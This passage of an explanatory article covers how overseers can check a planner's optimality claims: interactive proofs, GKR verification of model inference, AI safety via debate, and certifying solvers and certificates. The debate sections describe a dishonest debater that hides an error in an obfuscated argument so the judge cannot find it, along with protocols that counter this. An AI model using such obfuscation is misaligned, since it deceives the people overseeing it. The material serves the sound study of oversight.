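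To do so, the prover needs another false line, say 21 + 40y, which gives 21 at y = 0 and 61 at y = 1. This line agrees with the true line, 21 + 10y, only at y = 0. When the verifier picks y = 7, the false line gives 301, which is 99 modulo 101. The verifier computes the true value, 91, and rejects.

The prover has a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in the first round and, if that fails, another 1 in 101 chance in the second. Its total chance is 201/10,201, so the verifier catches it just over 98% of the time. No other choice of lines gives the prover a better chance. In general, for n variables that each appear to at most the power d, the chance of escape is at most nd/p, where p is the prime. A larger prime makes this chance as small as needed. With 60 variables, powers up to 3 and a prime near 2⁶¹, it is below one in 10¹⁶.

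As with Freivalds' test, the prover must commit to its answer before it learns the challenge. A prover that knew the challenge would be 10 could send a line that gives both the total 12 and the true value 52. The guarantee also depends on the theorem being correct, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean.

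### From sums to shortest plans

The protocol is useful to an overseer because many claims about plans can be turned into sums. Take the claim that no tour is shorter than the planner's. We can write a candidate tour as a string of zeros and ones, and write a logical formula that is true exactly when the string describes a shorter tour. We then replace "not a" with 1 − a and "a and b" with a × b, which turns the formula into a polynomial. It equals 1 for every shorter tour and 0 for every other string, so adding it up over all strings counts the shorter tours. The planner's tour is optimal exactly when the count is 0. (The prime has to be larger than the number of strings, or a positive count could leave a remainder of 0.)

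So a verifier can check in polynomial time that a tour is the shortest, even when the tour has no short certificate.

Adi Shamir went much further and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of questions a program can answer using polynomial memory. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, dates the result to 1992. Questions in PSPACE can alternate between "for some" and "for every", as in "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move...". The protocol handles "for every" by multiplying where sumcheck adds. Each multiplication can double the powers in the polynomial, so the protocol needs extra steps to reduce them. Nothing beyond PSPACE has an interactive proof, because a program with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best strategy by trying every possible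 conversation.

Shamir's theorem implies that a polynomial-time verifier can, in principle, check claims about very long plans, even though Bylander showed that planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete. "There is a plan with at most k steps" and "there is no plan with fewer than k steps" can both be decided with polynomial memory, so a prover can convince the verifier of both when they are true. For the row of 60 switches, whose shortest plan has 2⁶⁰ − 1 steps, the verifier could confirm that number without seeing the plan. The protocol doesn't rely on the counting pattern, so it works just as well for plans without one.

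*iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that certifies its results interactively. A model checker works out whether a system, such as a circuit, can ever reach a forbidden state, which is much like asking whether a plan can reach a goal.

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier that took part, because someone who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the challenges were random or the two parties agreed on them beforehand. The usual remedy, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, computes each challenge by applying a fixed public hash function to the prover's earlier messages, so anyone can check the challenge. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* points out that the resulting proof is secure only if certain computations are hard.

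### What the proof costs the prover

The honest prover in the sumcheck protocol has to do all the adding that the verifier avoids, which for the tour means going through every string. A network that produced the optimal tour in a second would still need an astronomical amount of computation to prove that it was optimal. IP = PSPACE assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real planner has.

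Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum reduced the prover's work in 2008 with a protocol called GKR after their initials. Their proofs are doubly efficient, meaning the prover does little more work than the original computation took and the verifier does far less. The protocol treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The prover starts with a claim about the output, and a round of sumcheck turns it into a claim about the layer below, evaluated at a random point. This continues down to the input, which the verifier knows, so it can check the final claim directly. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers but hardly at all with their width, so the protocol saves the most work on wide, shallow computations. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* reports that the prover's overhead is a logarithmic factor, which later improvements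 by Justin Thaler reduced to a constant factor.

Researchers now apply GKR to language models. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a publisher registers a model's weights, an untrusted machine runs the model, and a verifier on the customer's side checks the machine's work without repeating it. The verifier in *Sable* (2026) first runs some checks that take little computation, so that a proof about a model with different weights fails before any heavy computation begins.

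These systems prove that a particular model produced a particular output. They don't provide evidence that the output is good, because a bad tour also passes if the model did produce it. To establish optimality with GKR, the planner would have to run an exact search that the overseer already trusts, and the protocol would only save the overseer from repeating it.

### Training a model to prove its answers

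The honest prover in these theorems is an algorithm that someone designed, whereas a learned planner has to learn both to find solutions and to prove them correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer correct.

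Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a small optimality problem. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. To prove it, the prover supplies two integers, −1 and 3, for which 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. This is the simplest kind of interactive proof, in which the prover sends a single message and the checker asks no questions.

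The team tested the models on 1,000 pairs that they had not seen in training.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the checker's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

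The model in the second row gave the right answer for nearly 99% of pairs but could prove it for only 60%. An overseer who insisted on a proof would have rejected more than a third of its answers, almost all of them right. Reinforcement learning needs no example proofs, but it was slow. One run in the paper took four million rounds of training to raise the proof rate from 40% to 79.3%. The most effective method was to train on examples that included steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the proof. Models trained this way could also prove answers that needed more steps than their examples did.

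The checker never accepts a wrong divisor, whatever the input or model. The 96% figure is an average over pairs drawn from a particular distribution, and could be lower for other pairs. Each task also needs a hand-written checker and a separately trained model. Amit and colleagues regard the now widespread practice of training models on automatically verifiable rewards as an application of their reinforcement method.

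### Two provers and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that an overseer could use two provers instead of one. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a much less capable judge decides who wins. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Checking whether a tour is the shortest possible takes a single exchange. One debater, Alice, presents a tour and claims it is optimal. Her opponent, Bob, wins if he names a shorter one, and the judge only has to add up its length. If Bob can always find a shorter tour when one exists, his failure to name one shows that Alice's tour is optimal.

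Longer plans need more rounds of debate. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that 2⁶⁰ steps lead from one state to another. She names the state halfway, the other debater, Bob, picks the half he thinks is false, and they repeat this for the half he picked. After 60 rounds a single action is left, and the judge checks its preconditions. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proved that, when the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge runs in polynomial time, debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

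The judge of a debate needs to read very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge has to inspect. In its protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the location of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location, Alice's result and its two inputs, which come to 23 bits for a computation with about a million operations. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs at least log n bits, so this number can't be improved much.

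These results assume that Bob can find any mistake. If he couldn't find a shorter tour even when one existed, his silence is no evidence that the proposed tour is the shortest.

### Why human judgement breaks the one-prover theorem

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why researchers turned to debate even though IP = PSPACE may seem to make a second prover unnecessary. A person often has to judge whether a piece of AI output, such as a clause in a legal contract, is acceptable. Theorists model this person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reaches its answers.

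In the last step of sumcheck, the verifier had to evaluate g at (10, 7). This is simple arithmetic if g is an ordinary formula, but not if g stands for a reviewer's judgement. The reviewer can answer a question encoded as a string of zeros and ones, such as whether clause 14 is fair, but the numbers 10 and 7 don't encode any question. To evaluate g there, the verifier would need to know the reviewer's method of judging as a series of additions and multiplications. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as needing to "read the code" of human judgement.

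Debate avoids the problem because Bob can point to one judgement that Alice misreported, and the judge can ask the reviewer about it. The debate theorem still holds when everyone can consult the same oracle, a property theorists call relativizing. IP = PSPACE lacks this property.

No other one-prover protocol can fill the gap completely. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that some computations with an oracle have no efficient interactive proof. If the result depends on thousands of unpredictable answers from the oracle, and one wrong answer would change it, the verifier has to check them all.

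One prover is enough, however, if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the oracle's answers can't change the result. If changing the result takes more than 5% wrong answers, a prover with a false result must have misreported more than 5% of the answers, and the probability that 100 random checks all miss them is below 0.6%. The full protocol is more complicated, because the verifier must also confirm that the prover asked the oracle the right questions. A second protocol by Chen and colleagues needs only one question to the oracle, but it requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to do this when the oracle is a person.

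Chen and colleagues think it is natural to expect robustness where fallible people supply the answers, since we can rephrase a question or take a majority vote. But a claim that a plan is optimal isn't robust, because one better plan refutes it.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time. Alice writes out her whole argument, including every human judgement it relies on. Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step, which may require asking a person only one question.

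*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to doubly-efficient debate and gives software as an example. Under this protocol, a model that has written a program would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was attractive partly because nobody had to write all this down, since in the original version Alice only has to break down the parts that Bob questions. Doubly-efficient debate also needs a complete argument of manageable length, which a learned planner may not have.

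### Obfuscated arguments

Letting Alice break up her claims as she goes is risky when the debaters have limited computing power, because a dishonest debater can make an argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. Beth Barnes described this danger in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Her example is a false claim by Alice that 10,403, which is 101 × 103, is prime. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and 10,403 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If Bob picks the first range, he can keep narrowing it down until Alice has to claim that 101 doesn't divide 10,403, and the judge will see that it does. If he picks any other range, Alice's claims about it are true and she wins.

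Bob can easily factor a number this small, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. Both debaters can still use a fast test to confirm that such a number isn't prime, so Bob knows for certain that Alice is wrong. Yet without the factors, he has to guess which range to pick in every round, and his chance of guessing right every time is negligible.

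Bob's honest position is that one of these ten claims is false, but he doesn't know which. The original debate gives him no credit for saying so. The judge can't simply side with him either, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

An optimality claim gives Alice the same opportunity. She can divide all possible plans into groups and claim that no group contains a better plan than hers. Bob may have good reason to think a better plan exists and still lose because he can't find it.

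### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol gives Bob a way to express this kind of doubt. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, as before. Bob then states how likely each one is to be true and how these probabilities depend on one another. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until they reach one a person can judge. Alice earns points in proportion to how wrong Bob's probability turns out to be, but only if she got the direction right.

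Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of them is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which implies that Alice's overall claim is false. To score, Alice has to pick a subclaim that Bob has misjudged. Because she can't find the false one, she will probably pick a true one, and then he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about 1 point, so her reward is tiny.

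The protocol also rejects some honest arguments. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can give the same answer, and he will again be off by only 10 points on each. The two cases look the same to the judge, so the protocol rejects both. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If every subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, then the conclusion has at most a probability ρe of being wrong.

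One example is whether a majority of studies support a drug. If two thirds support it, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to be flawed to overturn the result, so ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

If Alice has a stable argument in which she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, she can earn at least a certain average score by being honest, whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score close to the level set by her share of correct answers, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Therefore, if Alice trains to score as high as possible against a Bob who always adapts to her, she will correctly answer more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

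The theorem allows the assumptions about Alice's arguments to fail on no more than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, five rounds and a target of 95% correct answers, that is about one question in 410,000. Bob's computation also grows by a factor of eight with every extra subclaim, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The theorem covers only questions for which the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof short enough to check with access to human judgement. Unless NP equals coNP, the question "is this tour the shortest?" does not meet this condition in general.

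The paper's July 2026 version acknowledges that an earlier preprint had a mistake in the main theorem, because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found the mistake, repaired the proof and became co-authors.

### A protocol that samples the evidence

In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In it, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of her subclaims at random for the next round. He no longer estimates probabilities.

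Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which papers are bad, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about a quarter, of finding a false claim. If Alice claimed that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim could mislead the judge, and Bob would rightly object that the argument is too sensitive.

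Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the earlier protocol. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. In the example, he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. He then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, so if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an error.

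The chance of catching a false claim in a debate of d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the judge runs the debate many times. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, about 4,700 debates are enough for a 99% chance of catching one. Checking every paper at every level would take 99⁵, or roughly 9.5 billion, judgements.

The new guarantee is stronger than the old one because it holds for each question, not only on average. Bob's honest strategy also works against any strategy Alice uses, so he doesn't have to adapt to how she cheats. Li and colleagues argue that this should make training easier, but their paper contains no experiments.

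They also prove that no protocol can do much better. If the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions for an argument of this form. This makes optimality hard to check. When Alice divides the alternatives into 99 groups and claims that none of them contains a better plan, all 99 subclaims must be true. Each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 99, and picking groups at random saves nothing over checking every group.

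There are two ways around this limit. If the subclaims are exact calculations, the verifier can use their internal structure, as sumcheck does, though the prover must then do much more work. Or, if Bob knows where the better plan is, he can name it. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that Bob knows only the answers he learns by asking.

All of this theory also defines the judge's answers as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly criticizes classical interactive proofs for modelling the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, when human reviewers make mistakes. A stable argument can survive a few mistaken judgements about subclaims, but it gives no protection if the judge is wrong about the subclaim that decides the debate.

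### Agreeing on what to check

A debate needs a claim that both sides understand in the same way. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how much communication it takes to reach that shared understanding. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, with probability at least 1 − δ, their assessments of every objective end up within ε of each other.

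Nayebi proves a lower bound on the communication this requires. With enough objectives or enough agents, the amount becomes impractically large. If the objectives are unrelated, agreeing on one gives the agents no information about the others, so they have to discuss each one. Greater computing power or perfect rationality doesn't help, because the agents still can't deduce information that nobody has given them.

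The bound assumes that the agents must agree on all M objectives, and it describes the worst case, in which the objectives and the agents' initial beliefs make agreement as hard as possible. Agreement could be much easier if people's values are closely related, or if a short list covers most of what matters. The bound is also of little relevance to a delivery company that has written down one cost function, because the company and its planner have only one objective to agree on. It applies to the earlier task of writing the specification, when many people want many different things from a plan.

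## Solvers that prove their answers

When the specification is exact and there is a single quantity to minimize, an overseer can sometimes get a written proof instead of questioning a prover. A certifying algorithm returns an answer together with a certificate, and a separate program checks whether the certificate proves the answer correct. The overseer has to trust this checker but not the solver, which is usually much larger.

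*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) compares certifying solvers with two other defences against bugs. Testing a solver covers only the cases the testers included. Formally verifying it covers every possible input, but usually takes a prohibitive amount of work. A certifying solver may still contain bugs, but if one of them leads to a wrong answer, a sound checker will reject that answer.

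### Five comparisons on the road map

In the road network from the first section, the planner's route s, a, b, t costs 5. The roads out of s and into t were enough to prove that every route costs at least 4. To prove a bound of 5, a solver can give each junction a value: 0 for s, 2 for a, 3 for b and 5 for t. The overseer then checks that no road raises the value by more than its cost.

| Road | Rise in value | Cost |
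|---|---|---|
| s to a | 2 | 2 |
| s to b | 3 | 5 |
| a to b | 1 | 1 |
| a to t | 3 | 6 |
| b to t | 2 | 2 |

The value rises from 0 to 5 along every route from s to t. Each road costs at least as much as the value rises along it, so every route costs at least 5, and the planner's route, which costs 5, is optimal. These five comparisons cover every route. Even on a map with a billion routes, the overseer would need only one comparison per road.

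The overseer doesn't need to know where the values came from, because a poor set of values can fail the check or give a weak bound, but it can't give a false one. If the solver gave t the value 6, the value would rise by 3 along the road from b to t, which costs only 2, so the checker would reject the certificate. The values 0, 2, 2 and 4 pass all five comparisons but prove only the old bound of 4.

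### Linear-programming duality

The junction values are an example of linear-programming duality. A linear program minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. To write the road problem this way, let x(u, v) be the amount of traffic on the road from u to v, and let c(u, v) be its cost. One unit of traffic leaves s and arrives at t, and all traffic that enters a or b also leaves it. The linear program minimizes the sum of c(u, v) × x(u, v) over all roads, with every x(u, v) at least zero.

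Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. The road problem has one traffic constraint per junction, so its dual has one value y per junction:

- maximize y(t) − y(s),
- subject to y(v) − y(u) ≤ c(u, v) for every road from u to v.

Any values that satisfy the dual's constraints give a lower bound on the original problem's optimal cost, by the argument about rises in value. By the strong duality theorem, if a linear program has an optimal solution, the best of these bounds equals the optimal cost. So every linear program with an optimal solution has a certificate with no gap. This carries over to shortest routes, because splitting traffic between several routes never costs less than sending all of it along the cheapest one.

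### Checking plans, and checking that no plan exists

A plan needs no separate proof that it is valid, because programs such as VAL, which Richard Howey and Derek Long published in 2003, can check it directly and compute its cost. A formally verified validator has also existed since 2018.

A validator can't check whether a plan has the minimum cost. The International Planning Competition has had a track for optimal planners since 2004, and as Mugdan and colleagues recount, its organizers had to find the minimum costs in advance. They used solvers that were each designed for one type of problem, or proved lower bounds on paper, and neither method can be reused for a new type of problem.

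If a planner reports that a task has no solution, the validator has no plan to check. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced certificates for this case in 2017. One way to prove that a task is unsolvable is to give a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no goal state and has no action leading out of it. Suppose a driver at b wants to reach a. The set {b, t} proves that this is impossible, because the only road out of b leads to t and no road leaves t. In a real task the set may be far too large to list, so the certificate describes it with a logical formula, which the checker uses instead. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certification to problems in which timing matters.

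### Certifying that no plan is cheaper

Mugdan and colleagues tested two ways to certify that a plan is optimal. One reduces the question to whether a modified task is unsolvable. For example, to show that no plan has a cost below 5, a program adds a cost counter to the task and blocks any action that would bring the total to 5 or more. If the modified task has no solution, the original has no plan below that cost.

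This translation can turn an easy problem into a very hard one. Suppose a room has n lights, each with its own switch, and the goal is to turn them all on. A good planner finds the optimal plan after examining n states. But to prove that flipping n − 1 switches is not enough, the same planner has to examine nearly every combination with at least one light off, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 of those. The certificate also doesn't cover the translation, so a bug there would go unnoticed.

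The other method reasons about lower bounds directly. Its main rule applies to any state other than a goal and adds the cost of each available action to the lower bound for the state that action leads to. The smallest of these sums is a lower bound on the cost from the original state. On the road map, the bound for t is 0, so the bound for b is 2 + 0 = 2. For a it is the smaller of 1 + 2 and 6 + 0, which is 3, and for s it is the smaller of 2 + 3 and 5 + 2, which is 5. In planning tasks, the rule applies to whole sets of states at once.

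The team tried this second method on 1,827 standard tasks. The planner had 30 minutes to find a plan and write the certificate, and the checker had four hours. One version of the planner searched without estimating the remaining cost. The other used hmax, which estimates this cost as if actions never made a condition false and only the most expensive condition mattered.

| Planner | Tasks solved without certificates | Certificates written | Certificates checked |
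|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| Search with hmax | 793 | 652 | 558 |

Writing certificates made both planners, blind search and hmax, about ten times slower on average. Answers went unchecked only because of time and memory limits, and the checker found no wrong answers. The hmax planner solved 93 more tasks than blind search but had 49 fewer checked answers. Its certificates were larger because they needed a separate proof for every state that the hmax estimate had ruled out. An overseer may therefore get more certified answers from a planner that solves fewer tasks.

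### Turning a search into a proof

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) introduces certificates that should suit a wider range of planners. In proof logging, a solver writes down the steps of a proof as it runs. The proofs in this paper consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. An existing program, VeriPB, can check them. VAL confirms that the plan works and has cost B, and the certificate proves that no plan costs less than B.

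The certificate describes a property of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost spent on reaching it. It does so with a circuit, a sequence of constraints in which each constraint sets a new variable to 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Later constraints can use these variables, and the last one gives the result for the pair. Three proofs accompany the circuit:

1. The starting state with cost 0 has the property.
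2. If a pair has the property, so does every pair that one action can lead to while the cost stays below B.
3. No goal state with a cost below B has the property.

If a plan cost less than B, every pair along it would have the property, including the final pair, which the third proof rules out. On the road map, the property could be "the cost so far is at least the value of the junction". At s, both are 0. Each road adds at least as much to the cost as to the value, so the property still holds after each road, and the cost at t must be at least 5. The junction values are a simple certificate of this kind.

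Dold and colleagues show how to obtain the circuit and the proofs from A\* search, the most common method in optimal planning. A\* repeatedly picks the state with the smallest g + h and expands it, meaning that it works out which states are one action away. Here g is the lowest known cost of reaching the state, and h is a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost. If h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates, the path found to the first goal state A\* picks is an optimal plan.

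Suppose the map also has a road of cost 4 from s to a fifth junction, c, and the heuristic gives a remaining cost of at least 3 from c. For all the other junctions, h is 0. A\* expands s, a and b, then picks t at a cost of 5. It never expands c, because 4 + 3 is already 7. The property in the certificate then has two parts:

- **Expanded states.** The property holds at s with a cost of at least 0, at a with at least 2, at b with at least 3 and at t with at least 5.
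- **States that A\* reached but did not expand.** The heuristic must supply its own certificate, proving that a driver who is at c and has already spent at least 2 can't reach t for a total below 5.

The planner logs most of this during the search. B is unknown until the planner finds a plan, so it writes placeholders for the costs and defines them at the end.

The method covers hmax and pattern databases, which are tables of exact costs for a simplified task that keeps only some of the conditions. Mugdan and colleagues' rules don't handle pattern databases well. Dold and colleagues prove that logging slows the search by at most a constant factor with either heuristic. However, they report no experiments, and a constant factor can still be large. The tenfold slowdown and the coverage in the table above are for the older format.

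Other fields have gone further than planning in requiring certificates. Helmert and Schindler (2026) report in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* that the annual competition for solvers of logical formulas has required proofs since 2013, and that the competition for hardware model checkers introduced a similar rule in 2024. They also show how to translate a planning task with a cost limit into a hardware circuit, and they show that planning certificates are a special case of those used for hardware.

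*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) reproduces Dold and colleagues' theory in the proof assistant Isabelle. AI models wrote much of the formalization. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash worked under Traytel's guidance on the part up to the theorem that the certificates are sound. Claude Fable 5 did the rest, including the A\* certificates, with little intervention. Isabelle checks the proofs, but a reader still has to confirm that the definitions match the original paper, and the theorem doesn't rule out bugs in a particular checking program.

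### A certified tour of 85,900 cities

Lower bounds for tours also come from duality, but they are harder to find than those for routes. For example, six towns might form two clusters of three, with towns 1 km apart if they are in the same cluster and 10 km apart if they are not. A tour that visits one cluster, then the other, and returns home has four short legs and two long ones, for a total of 24 km.

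A linear program whose only requirement is two legs at each town gives a weak bound here, because two separate triangles meet the requirement at a total of 6 km. The solver can improve the bound by adding a cut, which is a constraint that every tour satisfies but some false solutions violate. In this case, the cut requires at least two legs between the clusters.

The dual then assigns a charge of ½ to each town and 9 to the gap between the clusters. A short leg touches two towns, so its charges add up to 1, which is its length. A long leg also crosses the gap, so its charges add up to ½ + ½ + 9 = 10, which is also its length. Every tour has two legs at each of the six towns, which contributes 6, and crosses the gap at least twice, which contributes at least 18. So no tour is shorter than 24 km. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used linear programming in this way to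 prove that a tour of 49 American cities was optimal, and their proof was short enough to check by hand.

Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, did the same on a much larger scale. The "cities" came from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program had found a tour of length 142,382,641 without proving it was the shortest. Concorde, a solver that produces lower bounds, took more than 136 CPU years (years of work for a single processor) to prove that it was.

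The certificate contains the tour, 18,312 inequalities, and dual values that prove a lower bound of about 142,381,678. This bound shows that the tour is at most 0.0007% too long. To close the remaining gap of 963 units, Concorde split the problem into cases. Every tour crosses the boundary around a group of cities an even number of times, so it crosses either exactly twice or at least four times. Concorde handled these two cases separately and split them again where necessary. The final cases together cover every tour, and the bound in each is above 142,382,640. All the distances are whole numbers, so no tour is shorter than 142,382,641.

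The checker has 6,646 lines of code and doesn't include a linear-programming solver. Such solvers round their numbers and often return dual values that slightly violate the constraints. The checker corrects the violations, which lowers the bound slightly, and calculates without rounding, so the bound is valid even if the solver's arithmetic was inaccurate.

Checking took 569 hours, roughly one two-thousandth of the search time. Nearly all of that time was for 826 unusual cuts, each of which the checker had to justify by solving a smaller tour problem. Checking the bounds in all the final cases took only 70 seconds. Applegate and colleagues could have saved considerable time by also storing proofs for the difficult cuts, but this would have made the 32-megabyte certificate much larger.

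University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes the 85,900-point problem as the largest travelling salesman problem that anyone has solved. Newer records for larger problems are for the best known tour, which has not been proved optimal. For a tour of cities around the world, the University of Waterloo lists a record of 7,515,755,912 metres, which Yuichi Nagata found on October 17, 2025. His heuristic started from a collection of tours that included Helsgaun's 2021 record, and it improved on that record by 44 metres. Helsgaun's tour had stood for more than four years without being optimal, so a long search without improvement does not prove that a tour is optimal, as a matching lower bound would.

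### A proof of 200 terabytes

Certificates aren't always so compact. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that they can't. Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

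A computer can check a successful split of the first 7,824 numbers into two groups in a second, but proving that no split works for the first 7,825 is much harder. The team used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Each number has a variable that records its group. For each triple, one clause requires at least one of its numbers to be in the first group, and another requires at least one to be in the second.

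When no solution exists, the solver can output a proof in a format called DRAT. The proof is mainly a list of clauses the solver added. To check a typical added clause, the checker assumes it is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not x or y" and "x or y", and the solver adds the clause "y". If y were false, the first clause would make x false and the second would make x true. This is a contradiction, so the new clause is correct.

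The solver divided the problem into a million parts and took about 35,000 CPU hours, or two days on 800 processor cores. The full proof is almost 200 terabytes, too large to share, so Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided the problem. From this file, anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in another 16,000.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check by a formally verified program. This check required a more detailed proof, which took up 389 terabytes.

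| | 85,900-city tour | Pythagorean triples | Triples, verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | over 136 CPU years | about 4 CPU years | 1.4 CPU years |
| Certificate | 32 megabytes | almost 200 terabytes | 389 terabytes |
| Checking | 24 days | 1.8 CPU years | 7.1 CPU years |

The verified check took five times as long as the search it checked, plus another 2.4 CPU years to convert the proof. An overseer with less computing power than the solver couldn't have carried it out. The tour's certificate is small because one set of dual values rules out an enormous number of tours at once, whereas the SAT proof lists its deductions one by one.

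The failure at 7,825 has a short explanation. In every successful division of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are together in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are together in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. But the solver also had to establish by computation that every successful division groups these numbers this way. Some certificates probably have to be long, as the section on complexity theory explains, but Heule and colleagues leave open whether this theorem has a proof that a person could read.

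### What the certificate leaves unchecked

As with the Lean code for OpenAI's proof, a solver's certificate covers only the formula the solver received, not the translation from the original problem. In the Pythagorean triples work, the translation program is only 19 lines long, so a person can check it by reading it.

Solvers also add shortcuts that need their own justification. Swapping the two groups makes no real difference, so Heule and colleagues assigned the number 2,520 to one group in advance to avoid searching equivalent divisions twice. Their DRAT proof covers this step. *The Refutation Gap* (2026), which certifies the smallest size of certain logic circuits, uses a similar shortcut. Its formula leaves out some circuits on the grounds that they can't be part of a minimal solution, but its DRAT proof doesn't certify that argument.

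The same problem arises when an AI agent rewrites an optimization model to make it easier to solve, because the solver's proof is then about the rewritten model. *RPX* (2026) certifies how the original and rewritten models are related, using exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. It doesn't check whether the original model matches the description in words, and nobody has formally verified its checker.

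### Lower bounds for learned planners

A learned planner rarely supplies a lower bound, because it can find a good plan without proving anything about the alternatives. Many networks estimate the remaining cost from each state, but these estimates are learned from examples and can be too high.

A single overestimate can make A\* miss the optimal plan. Suppose a network estimates the remaining cost on the road map, giving the correct value of 2 at b but 6 at a, where the true cost is 3. After expanding s, A\* compares 2 + 6 = 8 for a with 5 + 2 = 7 for b. It expands b, reaches t at a cost of 7 and stops, without finding the route that costs 5. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanPlan* that neither testing a heuristic on examples nor learning its values from solved tasks can prove that it is admissible. Other researchers have derived statistical guarantees for neural heuristics,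 but these still allow some overestimates, so A\* may return a suboptimal plan.

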